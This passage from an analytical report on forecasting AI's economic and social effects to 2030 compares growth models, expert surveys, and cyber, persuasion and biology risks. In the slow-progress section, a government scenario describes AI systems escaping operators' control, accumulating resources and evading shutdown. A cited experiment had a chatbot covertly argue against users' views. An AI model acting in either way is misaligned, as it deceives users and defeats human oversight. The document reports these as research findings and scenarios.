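Some of the model's omissions understate the harm. In the model, workers who lose their jobs do not cut their spending enough to cause further job losses, although this happens in an ordinary recession. Displaced workers who change occupation also earn the full wage of their new group immediately, whereas studies of past layoffs find losses of 10 to 20 percent. The extreme scenario is therefore not a worst case for workers. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks and political reactions to AI.

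Anthropic published the paper through its Anthropic Institute, and the authors state that their views are not necessarily the company's. The affiliation matters because Anthropic sells AI and its usage records supply the starting value for the affected share. But views within the company differ. Fortune (2026) contrasts Peter McCrory, one of the authors, who sees little disruption of jobs so far, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expects it to come fast and perhaps to require something on the scale of a universal basic income.

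The inputs deserve more scrutiny than the affiliation, because the affected share and adoption share for mid-2026 rest on data but every value for 2030 is an assumption. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says that the next year or two will show how fast capability, adoption and productivity are rising. Output will take longer to show which scenario is closest, since the three hardly differ before the end of 2027.

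### Progress and adoption separated

The scenarios raise capability and adoption together, which hides how much each contributes. Applying the working formula to the four combinations of progress and adoption from the start of the report separates the two effects. Raising adoption from 20 to 60 percent increases the TFP gain from 0.7 to 2.2 percent with modest capability, and from 4.8 to 14.4 percent with extreme capability.

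Compared with the slowest case, faster adoption alone adds 1.4 percentage points, faster progress alone adds 4.1, and both together add 13.7. More than half of the difference between the slowest and fastest cases therefore appears only when progress and adoption are both fast, so it cannot be attributed to either one alone.

Progress seems to matter more than adoption in these figures. Fast progress with slow adoption produces a larger gain than slow progress with fast adoption, but only because AI saves more on each task (0.80 versus 0.30 in logarithms). AI does less of all work in the first case, 10 percent compared with 12 percent. If the saving per task were 0.30 in both cases, the first would produce a gain of 1.8 percent, slightly less than the 2.2 percent in the second.

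Treating the gain per task purely as a matter of capability is questionable, because a firm can save more with the same AI by training its staff and changing how it checks their work. If changes like these, rather than better models, raised the gain to 0.80, fast adoption with slow progress would give 5.8 percent, and fast progress with slow adoption would give only 1.8 percent.

The range for adoption is also narrower than it could be. If adoption stayed at the 10 percent assumed for mid-2026, even extreme capability would give only 2.4 percent, while modest capability with 100 percent adoption would give 3.6 percent. The calculation is good evidence that very large gains need both fast progress and fast adoption, but it cannot show which matters more.

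### What the AI of 2026 could still add

Even if AI capability is frozen, adoption remains uncertain. The earlier estimate of a 0.5 percent TFP gain under frozen capability assumes 20 percent adoption. With the same affected share (0.14) and gain per task (0.30), TFP would rise by 1.5 percent at 60 percent adoption and by 2.5 percent at 100 percent.

The 0.14 covers only tasks for which people already use AI, so the table below also uses the share of work that AI could feasibly help with. Korinek and colleagues describe 0.2 as the low end of the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, 0.3 as the middle and 0.5 as near the high end. Those ratings date from 2023, so none of these values requires progress after 2026.

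| Affected share, with a gain per task of 0.30 | 20 percent adoption | 60 percent adoption | 100 percent adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14, observed | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.20, feasible (low) | 0.7 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.30, feasible (middle) | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.50, feasible (high) | 1.8 | 5.4 | 9.0 |

The figures are percentage gains in TFP over the no-AI path. The last column shows what existing AI might eventually add, not a forecast for 2030, because adoption reaches only 60 percent by then even on the fast path. Its figures are also on the high side, since people tend to start with the tasks on which AI saves most.

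Even so, the 0.5 percent estimate is conservative mainly because it assumes slow adoption and defines affected work narrowly, and much less because it assumes that AI stops improving. With the middle feasible share, existing AI at 60 percent adoption would add more than four times as much as the modest scenario, even though that scenario allows for some progress.

The 1.1 percent estimate in the middle row assumes that AI assists 6 percent of all work. US workers already reported using it for 6.3 percent of their hours in the spring of 2026. If those reports are accurate and the savings are as large as the formula assumes, most of that gain has already happened. If the workers exaggerated, 0.5 percent is the safer estimate.

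The starting gain per task is uncertain too. Korinek and colleagues start the substantial scenario at 0.35 and the extreme one at 0.45, although all three scenarios describe the same AI in mid-2026. Using 0.45 would raise every figure in the table by half.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two deliberately extreme futures for 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job at least as well as a person and can copy themselves. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of each, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges.

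| Average over the simulations | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, percent a year | 1.8 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| GDP in 2045, with no AI = 1 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

Tool World resembles the modest scenario, but its small gain of 3 percent by 2045 is a poor check on that scenario because the two models include almost entirely different effects. In Tool World, AI raises output only by helping researchers find new ideas, with each researcher producing 1.1 to 1.9 times as many as without it. Sytsma leaves out the direct savings when workers such as accountants or support agents use AI, which make up nearly all of the modest scenario's gain. The 3 percent is therefore also a low figure for what assistance from AI could add.

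Agent World differs from the modest scenario in assuming that AI agents are perfect substitutes for workers. Each agent does the work of one to ten workers, depending on the simulation, and buying more computers adds more agents, so growth no longer depends on the number of people. In the modest scenario, AI does 4 percent of the work, and the economy still needs people for nearly everything else.

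Sytsma points out that studies of existing AI suggest it complements human labour, which fits Tool World better, and that growth in Agent World would probably be much lower if this remained true. The results also assume that AI is safe and that workers change jobs without friction. He intends these results as an upper bound on the benefits.

Growth also varies widely across Agent World's simulations. The median growth rate is 4.6 percent, well below the mean, because a few runs grow extremely fast. In about 2 percent of runs, Agent World grows more slowly than Tool World because its agents are inefficient or short of computing power. The number of agents that a given amount of computing power can run matters most, followed by the share of GDP spent on computing power.

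For an estimate to 2030, the timing matters more than the size. The 5.8 percent is an average over twenty years, and in most simulations the gap between the two worlds opens at some point in the first 10 to 15 years, possibly after 2030. Applying the average to the next four years would therefore misread the result.

### GATE

Epoch AI's GATE model, the source of the 30 percent growth figure, also lets computers add to the workforce, but the growth comes much sooner. Investment pays for chips and for research that makes chips and algorithms more efficient. The extra computing power trains AI that can do more tasks and runs more copies of it, and the output of these digital workers pays for further investment. A single planner with perfect foresight chooses how much to invest to maximise the value of everyone's consumption over time.

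*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can take off long before AI can do every task. With the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, while 30 percent growth requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The paper also models three obstacles together: investors are unsure how far automation can go, AI developers capture only part of the value they create, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With these obstacles, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

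GATE differs from the modest scenario because it assumes that, given enough computing power, AI can replace people at any task without waiting for firms to adopt it. This includes physical work, for which AI would in practice need robots. Weak links don't explain the difference, since GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, close to the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use.

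The optimistic models predict fairly similar growth once AI does a similar share of the work. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does 30 percent of all work and growth is 15.4 percent, which lies between GATE's results with and without the added obstacles. The comparison is loose because GATE's figure covers the work AI can do, while Korinek and colleagues' figure covers the work people use it for. Still, it suggests that cautious and optimistic forecasters of 2030 disagree mainly about how soon AI will do a third of the work, and less about how that would affect growth.

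GATE's investment results are a reason to distrust its timing. The model's planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, nearly forty times what the largest cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026. Adding investor uncertainty and the developers' limited share of the benefits lowers initial investment only from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho take the gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but they cannot fully explain it. Investors may well be allowing for slow adoption, regulation and the cost of robots, all of which the model omits. Potlogea and Ho themselves call the model's default result of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

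Epoch AI does not present GATE's results as its own forecasts. According to Cunningham, Ege Erdil, who started the project, said he doubted 30 percent growth because he expected it to take longer than ten years and because the model might be wrong. Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI able to replace a remote worker outright might arrive around 2045, fifteen years after the end of the period that a 2030 estimate covers.

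## Assigning probabilities to the scenarios

Korinek and colleagues do not say how likely each of their scenarios is. A forecaster who wants a single expected figure, or who must decide how seriously to take the extreme case, needs probabilities from another source. The most detailed is a survey by Karger and colleagues, in which respondents estimated how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress are and how each would affect the US economy.

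### What the survey found

Karger and colleagues ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. They invited 4,866 experts and kept the answers of 69 economists and 52 "AI experts", about half of whom work at AI companies and half on AI policy. They also questioned 38 superforecasters (people whose past predictions were unusually accurate) and 401 members of the public. Answering the questions took about eight hours, and experts earned $100 an hour.

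Each respondent divided 100 percent probability among three scenarios for what AI can do at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do most week-long freelance software jobs, and in the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Respondents then forecast growth under each scenario, and once more without assuming any of them.

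| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability, percent: economists | 39 | 47 | 14 | |
| AI experts | 38 | 46 | 16 | |
| Superforecasters | 45 | 42 | 13 | |
| General public | 41 | 41 | 18 | |
| Median growth forecast for 2030, percent a year: economists | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| AI experts | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Median growth forecast for 2050, percent a year: economists | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
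| AI experts | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 3.0 |

The growth figures for 2030 are averages over 2025 to 2029, so the abilities in the rapid scenario would arrive only as that period ends. This partly explains why rapid progress adds so little, but it can't explain the figures for 2050, which cover 2045 to 2049. Economists who assume that AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 still expect growth of only 3.5 percent some fifteen years later. According to Karger and colleagues, the United States last grew faster than that over a full decade in 1992–2001.

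The economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to the long delays between earlier inventions and their measurable effects. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars. Several of these have nothing to do with AI, so a forecast of 3.3 percent growth does not show how much AI adds. The difference between the rapid and slow forecasts, 1.3 percentage points a year, is a better guide.

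The economists also disagreed widely around these averages. A quarter of them gave slow progress a probability of less than 17 percent, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. For rapid progress, the middle half of the answers ran from 7 to 20 percent.

These probabilities are probably out of date. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different group a shorter version of the same questions in its monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median economist in that group gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance and slow progress 25 percent, compared with 10 and 40 percent in the main survey. Some of that change may come from asking different people. But AI models have since reached several of the software and mathematics milestones in the slow scenario, which makes 39 percent look high for that scenario. It could still be the closest description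 if robots and self-driving cars lag behind.

The sample is another weakness. Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by one of the superforecasters who took part, points out that only 30 of the 2,209 people the researchers listed at AI companies completed the survey. The blogger suspects that those who see AI changing the most were too busy to answer. On the LEAP version of the questions, the blogger gave a 49 percent chance of rapid progress and forecast growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050. Nobody can check how the people who didn't reply would have answered, but clearly few respondents held views like these.

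### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Cunningham, who compiled the list of fourteen forecasts, argues that they differ mainly because the forecasters expect different rates of AI progress. Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, Acemoglu and the makers of GATE would expect similar growth if they agreed on what AI will be able to do.

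Karger and colleagues tested the idea on their own respondents and reached the opposite conclusion. They combined the economists' forecasts into one wide distribution of possible growth rates and split its variance, a measure of spread, into four parts.

| Source of the spread in forecasts of growth for 2030 | Share of variance, percent |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7 |
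| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1 |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9 |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3 |

Most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between economists. A typical economist who assumes rapid progress still thinks growth could be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.5 percent. Where economists do disagree, it is nearly all about how the economy would respond to a given level of AI. The pattern is the same for employment, unemployment, household income and inequality, and for 2050 as well as 2030.

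The 0.3 percent is so small because of how the calculation works. In absolute terms, that part of the variance equals

(variance of the economists' probabilities of rapid progress) × (growth under rapid progress − growth otherwise)²

The economists' forecasts imply that rapid AI progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, so changing its probability from 7 to 20 percent has little effect on expected growth.

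The paper gives an invented example with a larger gap. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent if it happens and 2.4 percent if it doesn't. The disagreement about AI progress accounts for 11 percent of the variance and the disagreement about its effects for 3 percent, so Cunningham's claim would hold for these two forecasters.

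Karger and colleagues combine the slow and moderate scenarios, which makes disagreement about AI look smaller than it is. An economist who is sure of slow progress and one who is sure of moderate progress count as agreeing about AI, and any difference this makes to their growth forecasts counts as disagreement about the economy. The effect is modest, at one or two percent of the variance, because the economists' probabilities of slow progress vary by roughly 30 points and growth differs by 0.6 points between the two scenarios. Counting that share as disagreement about AI would still leave disagreement about the economy much larger.

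Respondents may also have pictured different things when they assumed rapid progress, because the description has no upper limit and covers both software and robots. Karger and colleagues accept that this could explain some of the apparent disagreement about economics, but think the effect is small because the written explanations showed that people mostly read the scenarios in similar ways.

The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different groups of forecasts. Cunningham compares published estimates that range from 0.07 to 30 points a year, and the estimates at the two ends are based on very different assumptions about AI. The survey compares economists who nearly all expect growth in the low single digits. Even the published estimates don't differ only in their assumptions about AI, since GATE also assumes that firms use AI as soon as it can do a task, which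 is an assumption about the economy.

The survey's result is the more useful of the two for an estimate to 2030. It implies that even perfect knowledge of AI progress would leave most of the uncertainty, so a forecaster should vary adoption and the gain per task within each capability scenario. Bayesian Investor finds it plausible that different views on adoption explain most of the blogger's disagreement with the median forecast for 2030. The blogger argues that, further ahead, the distinction between capability and adoption will no longer hold, because sufficiently capable AI could run new companies itself, without existing ones having to adopt it.

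### How well experts have predicted AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts, from a LEAP survey in April and May. Respondents considered AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The median superforecaster said 2047.

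Multiplying the experts' two answers gives about a 20 percent chance by 2039. In February, experts on the same panel had given the rapid scenario a median probability of 20 percent by the end of 2030. The later question requires success in every occupation, while the rapid scenario only has to be the closest of three descriptions. But the rapid scenario also includes highly capable robots, so it is still hard to believe both answers. Because these probabilities depend so much on how the question is worded, they are accurate to within perhaps a factor of two.

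Past forecasts of AI progress have more often been too low than too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Of the tournament's questions, 38 now have answers, and four of those were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

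| Result | Experts, percent | Superforecasters, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25.0 | 7.2 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Average | 24.6 | 9.7 |

These four results are not independent, because one unexpected improvement in language models would raise all the scores. But at least one later forecast has erred in the same direction. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported a model at 3.1 hours.

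Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for a very hard mathematics benchmark was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. Forecasts for computer use and software engineering were fairly close, and only the cybersecurity forecast was far off, at about 20 points too low. Individual experts have also revised their dates for human-level AI in both directions, moving them earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026 (*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, 2026).

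The 2022 tournament is also a reason to raise economic forecasts less than capability forecasts. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Those outcomes depended on costs and on how much equipment companies would build, so they resemble AI adoption more than AI test scores do.

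However, AI adoption has so far outpaced economists' expectations. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues predicted that generative AI would assist 10 percent of US work hours in 2030, or 8 percent if progress is slow and 13 percent if it is moderate. The share had reached 6.3 percent by spring 2026. If it keeps growing at its rate since late 2024, it will pass 16 percent by the start of 2030.

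Individual participants in the 2022 tournament, including the superforecasters, did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't clearly beat that rule. People who were accurate about the near future also didn't tend toward any particular view of the distant future, so a good record on 2025 benchmarks is little help in deciding whose growth forecast for 2050 to trust. For 2030, it is reasonable to use a group's median instead of any one person's forecast, and to move some probability from slow progress to moderate and rapid.

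### Calculating an expected gain

An expected value is an average of possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The table applies the economists' probabilities to two sets of GDP gains for 2030. One set comes from the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. The other comes from the economists' own growth forecasts, with all growth above 2 percent a year from 2025 to 2029 attributed to AI.

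| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.14 | |
| GDP gain in the Korinek scenarios, percent | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 | |
| Probability × gain | 0.6 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| GDP gain from the economists' growth forecasts, percent | 0 | 3.0 | 6.5 | |
| Probability × gain | 0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

With the Korinek gains, the expected gain is about 9 percent, and half of it comes from the least likely case. **This illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast, because the probabilities and gains come from different sets of scenarios.** The economists assigned the 14 percent probability to a level of AI capability, but the 32.4 percent gain also requires that people use AI for 60 percent of the work it can help with, and many of the economists expect slow adoption even if progress is rapid. If rapid progress led to the extreme gain only half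 the time, and to the substantial gain otherwise, the expected gain would fall to 7.4 percent.

The last two rows avoid the mismatch because the same people supplied both the probabilities and the growth forecasts. These rows give only a quarter as much. Both calculations use the same probabilities, so the whole difference comes from beliefs about what AI does to the economy, as the survey's analysis of disagreement would suggest.

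The expected gain calculated with the Korinek figures is very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Moving 5 percentage points from slow to rapid progress adds 1.5 points to it, nearly as much as the entire gain in the modest scenario. Using the median probabilities of LEAP's economists, scaled to add up to 100 percent, raises the expected gain from 9.1 to 11.6 percent. Few people can say with confidence whether an event has a 14 or a 19 percent chance, so the expected gain should be reported with a wide range.

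In this example, the gain will also probably be below the average of 9.1 percent, because the slow and moderate cases both fall below it and together have an 86 percent chance. Anyone who reads "an expected gain of 9 percent" as the most likely result is likely to overestimate the gain.

### Which case a decision should rest on

Which case to plan for depends on the consequences of overestimating or underestimating AI's impact. A finance ministry that commits future tax revenue should use the conservative case, because a budget based on the 9.1 percent figure would fall short six times out of seven.

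The average suits decisions where an error twice as large does about twice the harm, and where the decision-maker can withstand a bad result. For example, a government choosing between two roads can use expected GDP if the benefits of both roads rise in proportion to GDP. A large investor with many separate projects can also use the average, unless weaker-than-expected results from AI would make them all fail together.

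Policy should be based on the extreme scenario when that scenario would do great harm and preparing for it is fairly cheap. Suppose a state could spend $2 billion now on an unemployment system able to handle three times as many claims, and that this would prevent $50 billion of harm if mass unemployment came. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of mass unemployment is above 4 percent. These figures are invented, but the method is useful because judging whether the chance is above 4 percent is easier than estimating the chance itself.

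Three quarters of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of at least 6.7 percent, which would justify the spending if rapid progress always caused mass unemployment. It may not, since the median economist expected an unemployment rate of only 6 percent in 2030 even with rapid progress. The average probability of rapid progress was 14 percent. If a third of rapid cases led to mass unemployment, the probability of mass unemployment would be 4.7 percent and the spending would only just be justified. If a quarter did, it would not be justified. A planner could start with the cheapest parts of the new system, such as its design, and build the rest if unemployment among office workers begins to rise.

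Karger and colleagues similarly argue that governments cannot plan only for the median outcome. In the rapid scenario, the median economist saw a one-in-ten chance that no more than 45.5 percent of adults would be working or looking for work by 2050, compared with about 62 percent today. Some measures are useful in every scenario. The economists predicted that support for retraining would raise the share of adults in the labour force by half a percentage point by 2030, and by a full point under rapid progress. Of these economists, 72 percent favoured such support, but several doubted that workers could retrain as fast as AI would advance in the rapid scenario.

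## Social effects that do not depend on wide adoption

The basic calculation multiplies the gain from AI by an adoption share, so a use of AI with only a few hundred users adds almost nothing to the estimate. That is reasonable for office work, but not where one person's success affects many others. A criminal group that uses AI to break into a hospital's computers, or a laboratory that uses it to find a drug, can change thousands of lives even if few firms adopt AI.

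GDP also captures little of these effects. If an attack shuts down a hospital's booking system for a week, the hospital carries out most of the cancelled operations later, so the harm to patients hardly appears in GDP. Even if AI raises TFP by only 0.7 percent by 2030, its social effects could still be large.

### Cybersecurity

Attackers have to find a flaw in a piece of software and then write an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something the owner has not allowed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was much better than earlier models at both steps. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first.

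The evidence for a jump in cyber capabilities is strongest for writing exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks and puts Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. On the old trend, models would have reached this level around November 2026, so defenders had about seven months less to prepare.

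It is less clear that the model is much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use of Anthropic's models, so organisations were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Most software has been checked far less, so the model would probably find more flaws elsewhere.

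Epoch AI concludes that if such models became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The damage to well-protected organisations is uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, but the journalist Tom Quinn notes that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The clearest danger is to organisations that are slow to install updates.

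### Persuasion

AI is now better than skilled people at changing minds in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in conversations with almost 7,000 people. The strongest group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement with the position they argued for by 8.3 percentage points, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more.

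In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate.

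AI's effect on people's opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

The participants had also agreed to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. Its 3,160 participants first had four weeks to get used to a chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in a different group that had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert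 arguments would produce a shift of 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation a shift of 21 points.

Lack of opportunity explains only part of this tenfold difference. In the covert group, 40 percent of people never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. If the whole effect came from the other 60 percent, it averaged only about 0.06 standard deviations among them, a sixth of the effect of an open conversation. Passing remarks are evidently much less persuasive than a conversation about the subject.

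The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it. AI has made it much easier to get a message accepted, but has done less to get it received. If a campaign persuades one voter in a hundred to have an open conversation, and each conversation has the 21-point effect, the overall vote moves by about 0.2 points, or less if the conversations take place months before the election. A shift of that size matters only in a very close election. Organisations that already have people's attention, such as charities and large campaigns, have the most to gain.

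### Biology

AI scores well enough on written tests to suggest that it could help an amateur do dangerous laboratory work. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

Mid-2025 models helped beginners much less in practice than such scores suggest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). People with AI usually got further through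 the intermediate steps, but both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial cannot rule out a substantial effect. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its confidence interval includes a 2.6-fold increase in the success rate, from 6.6 percent of people finishing to about 17 percent. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

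Later models could help more, especially with the parts of the work done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. In the laboratory trial, models often gave people incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Better models may make fewer of these errors, but they may help less with manual skill. There is still little evidence on newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI developer Reflection, describes a small test of written plans that involved no laboratory work and had no statistically significant result. Reflection's laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

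Experts overestimated how much AI would help in this trial, although they usually underestimate its benchmark scores. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the result. The median prediction was that 27 percent of people with AI would finish. After seeing the result, they expected 7 percent in a repeat with 2026 models and 11 percent in 2030. The earlier error is a reason not to convert benchmark scores directly into an estimate of danger, but it does not show that the lower forecasts are right.

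### Science and mathematics

A few people with a capable model can also make a scientific advance. GPT-6 Astra, for example, helped solve open problems in mathematics when only about a quarter of US firms used AI. Mathematicians can check and use the resulting proofs without waiting for other organisations to adopt AI.

These results take much longer to affect daily life. Many theorems have no immediate practical use. Clinical trials remain a bottleneck for new drugs even in the fastest scenario from the Government Office for Science, where AI discovers hundreds of drugs and trials run at unprecedented speed. In its "Augmented Growth" scenario, where AI progress continues at its recent pace, discovery doesn't become the main source of growth until the 2030s. Computing may be an exception, because a better algorithm can reach users in a software update.

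Harm can arrive sooner than benefits because attackers don't wait for approval. A company needs years to show that a promising drug is safe, while a criminal can use a working exploit the same day. Forecasters can therefore leave most of the practical benefits of new discoveries out of an estimate for 2030, but they should not assume a similar delay for attacks.

### Serious harm with slow progress

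The Government Office for Science finds that AI could cause significant harm "even without dramatic capability improvements". Its examples are cyberattacks, dangerous uses of AI's scientific abilities, systems operating outside human control, and people's dependence on AI.

Its two slow-progress scenarios assume the same AI capability, so their different outcomes come from other conditions. In "Slow Burn", defences generally keep pace with attackers because AI also helps people find and fix flaws. In "Open Frontier", attackers generally stay ahead. Criminals and states launch frequent attacks, and AI can run cyber campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then accumulate resources and evade shutdown.

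The scenarios differ in who can get the models. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download and modify are nearly as capable as the best private ones. This spreads the economic benefits more widely, but users can remove the safeguards, and authorities find it harder to monitor how people use the models.

The office gives no probabilities for these scenarios. Even "slow" progress means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026, so Open Frontier does not forecast what would happen if capabilities stopped improving. Recent incidents are better evidence for that case. The office cites Anthropic's 2025 report of a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work.

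### Estimating an effect that needs few users

A forecaster can estimate this kind of harm by multiplying five numbers:

expected damage per year = capable users × attempts per user × chance of success × damage per success × (1 − share of attacks that defences stop)

The chance of success here is the chance that an attack would succeed if no defence intervened. Most past attacks faced some defence, so using their success rate would count the defences twice.

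**The numbers in this example are invented.** They describe criminal groups that attack small firms and demand a ransom.

| | Without AI | AI, same defences | AI, better defences | AI, defences fall behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable groups | 200 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Attempts per group each year | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of success if nothing stops the attack, percent | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
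| Share of attacks that defences stop, percent | 60 | 60 | 85 | 40 |
| Successful attacks | 400 | 1,440 | 540 | 2,160 |
| Damage at $500,000 each, $ million | 200 | 720 | 270 | 1,080 |

AI raises the number of groups by half, doubles the number of attempts each group makes and slightly improves their chance of success. Together, these multiply the damage by 3.6. To bring the damage back to $200 million, defences would have to stop 89 percent of attacks instead of 60 percent. Even in the last column, the damage is only about 0.003 percent of US GDP, although more than 2,000 firms suffer an attack.

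*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to nine types of cyberattack. It first estimates the risk with little or no use of AI, then uses benchmark scores and expert judgment to estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and the damage they do. The AI of the time increased the estimated risk for seven of the nine types, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. Experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers and attempts than about the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but the method shows which assumptions need better evidence.

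For very rare events, the calculation gives the probability of a disaster in a given year. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates a 0.15 percent annual chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic. He estimates that, without new safeguards, an AI that helped attackers plan and enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza would raise that chance to about 1 percent. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90 percent range for the 14,000 figure is 1,200 to 305,000, so the estimate is mainly useful for comparing safeguards and identifying what to study next.

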